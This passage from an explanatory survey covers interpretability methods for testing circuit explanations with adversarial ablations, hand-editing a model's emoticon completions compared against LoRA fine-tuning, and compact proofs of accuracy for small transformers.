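The same test can check an explanation of a single prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text "< u , v", and it assigned a probability of 0.547 to the correct continuation, a closing angle bracket. They then looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction.

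With simple masks, which set each piece to its importance value, 14 pieces were enough. The graph looked easy to interpret. Information about the opening bracket passed through attention in layer 2 (the four layers are numbered 0 to 3), and MLP layers 2 and 3 then raised the score of the closing bracket. But the graph failed completely under adversarial masks. When the researchers included these masks in the search, the graph grew to 158 pieces.

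Simple masks were also misleading about the larger graph. They made its layer 1 attention outputs at the final position look unnecessary, because removing them left the probability of the bracket at almost 1. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs at that position from the full model reduced the probability from 0.547 to 0.015.

A second example gave similar results. After "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586.

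| Graph | Pieces | Probability of "her", simple masks | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with simple masks | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces carried information about the princess's gender and detected a verb that a pronoun might follow. They could produce "her" on their own, and did so better than the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failure under attack to the absence of the computation that suppresses other possible words. A 14-piece graph found with random masks also failed under attack, again giving "her" a probability below 0.0005.

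The larger graph was more robust but harder to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues traced its main paths but did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

### How much robustness to demand

A search with no limits would reject accounts that most researchers would consider correct. Networks can store more circuits than they have neurons, and idle circuits still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Their total is usually about 0.3 in either direction, because most of the noise cancels. But a search that ablates only the circuits with negative contributions leaves a total of about 5, which could change the prediction.

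That result would be weak evidence about how the network normally works. On another input, the noise would have different signs, and the same ablations would usually do little harm.

For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the decomposition with one value of r per piece for a whole batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens. The search can then raise the average divergence only through ablations that do damage across many inputs, and cannot fit them to the noise in each one. During training they used less compute by carrying the values of r over from one batch to the next and updating them three times on each.

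This restriction offers less protection in the graphs for single predictions, where the search uses only one prompt. Some of the 150 pieces in the pronoun graph may be there to withstand ablations that exploit noise in that prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing the answer on the ablations people might realistically perform. For example, someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would ablate the same pieces on every input. That set of pieces would be very unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave only on that text.

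### Editing emoticons by hand

To test whether the pieces were useful for interventions, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" as the mouth. They could not simply change how the model handled colons, because colons have many other uses.

They found six pieces in the MLP of layer 2, the third of the model's four layers, that were active mainly on the first characters of emoticons. They redirected the output of one piece towards the letter "o" without changing the direction it responds to, so it still became active in the same places but promoted a different token.

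They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. The LoRA training used either 10 or 947 examples. It rewarded the model for predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to its predictions on the 20 tokens before and after.

| LoRA training examples | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects across the dataset |
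|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA did better | Hand edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

Understanding the piece therefore gave no overall advantage when enough examples were available. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and say they picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. They think hand edits could help where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change. The hand edit itself used no labelled examples, but it required decomposing the whole model first.

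The scoring may also have favoured the hand edit, because it measured success only on tokens where the chosen piece was important. If an emoticon depended on one of the other five pieces instead, the scoring did not penalise an edit for leaving it unchanged and counted changing it as a side effect.

### Chosen ablations and chosen inputs

An account can be robust to adversarial ablations while a model edited on the basis of that account is vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The two tests search over different things:

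ablation test = maximum over r of the average KL divergence on ordinary inputs

input test = maximum over allowed inputs x of b(M*, x)

Here M* is the edited model, and b is the probability that it shows the unwanted behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the ablation test on the original model. They tested the edited model on ordinary text and did not report searching for inputs that would defeat the edit. Their edit added a behaviour, so it does not show how well the method would remove one.

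Like ordinary ablation, the ablation test can miss a route that outputs 0 on all the test data, because multiplying 0 by a mask still gives 0. The search could find such a route only by ablating another part of the network that was suppressing it. In a real decomposition, the weights behind that route could end up in the remainder or in pieces that never appear to matter.

The practical standard for robustness is also less suitable when someone may be trying to bring a behaviour back. An edit that fails on a few inputs in a million may be good enough for ordinary use, but an attacker needs to find only one of those inputs.

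A direct test would be to ablate all the components identified as important for a behaviour, then run the same prompt attacks on the edited model and a control. If ablating the components from an adversarial decomposition left fewer prompts that still elicit the behaviour than ablating those from an ordinary circuit, the stricter account would have helped remove the behaviour.

### Proofs about every input

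A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. Where an explanation did not cover part of the computation, they assumed that part behaved in the most harmful way possible, which they call pessimal ablation.

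The transformers had one attention head and no MLP layers. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The models solved the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. For this kind of transformer, being right on certain simple sequences guarantees being right on more complicated ones, so a shorter proof can check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace some exact calculations with worst-case estimates. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. In the table, v is how many different numbers can appear, k is the length of the list and d is the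 width of the model.

| Proof | Calculations | Growth in cost | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | vᵏ⁺¹ × k × d | 99.9% |
| Check simple sequences | 2²⁵ | v³ × k² | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | v² × k² + v² × d | 70.2% |

Checking simple sequences took about four million times less calculation than running every input, and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Lengthening the list from four numbers to five multiplies the calculation by 80 for the exhaustive proof, but only by about 1.6 for the proof from simple sequences. Exhaustive proofs are impossible for ordinary language models, because even the 67-million-parameter model has about 10²⁴⁰⁷ possible inputs of 512 tokens.

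The proven accuracy can also measure how good an explanation is. Some of the proofs treated the attention calculation as if it depended on a single direction. The closer this was to true for a model, the higher the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

A guarantee about average accuracy is much weaker than a guarantee that a behaviour is gone. An accuracy bound of 95.3 percent allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Ruling out a behaviour that appears on a single input would require a bound within 0.000006 percentage points of 100. In these experiments, only the exhaustive proof was precise enough. For very small networks, a solver like the one Uddin and colleagues used can find even a single narrow region of inputs where the behaviour remains.

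The main obstacle for larger models is noise. Simplifying each weight matrix introduces a small error, and a proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way unless that can be ruled out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. An unrestricted search for ablations has a similar problem. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could instead guarantee typical errors, which would no longer cover the worst case.

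*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and presents the approach as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Complete explanations of large models remain a distant goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from seeking them and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
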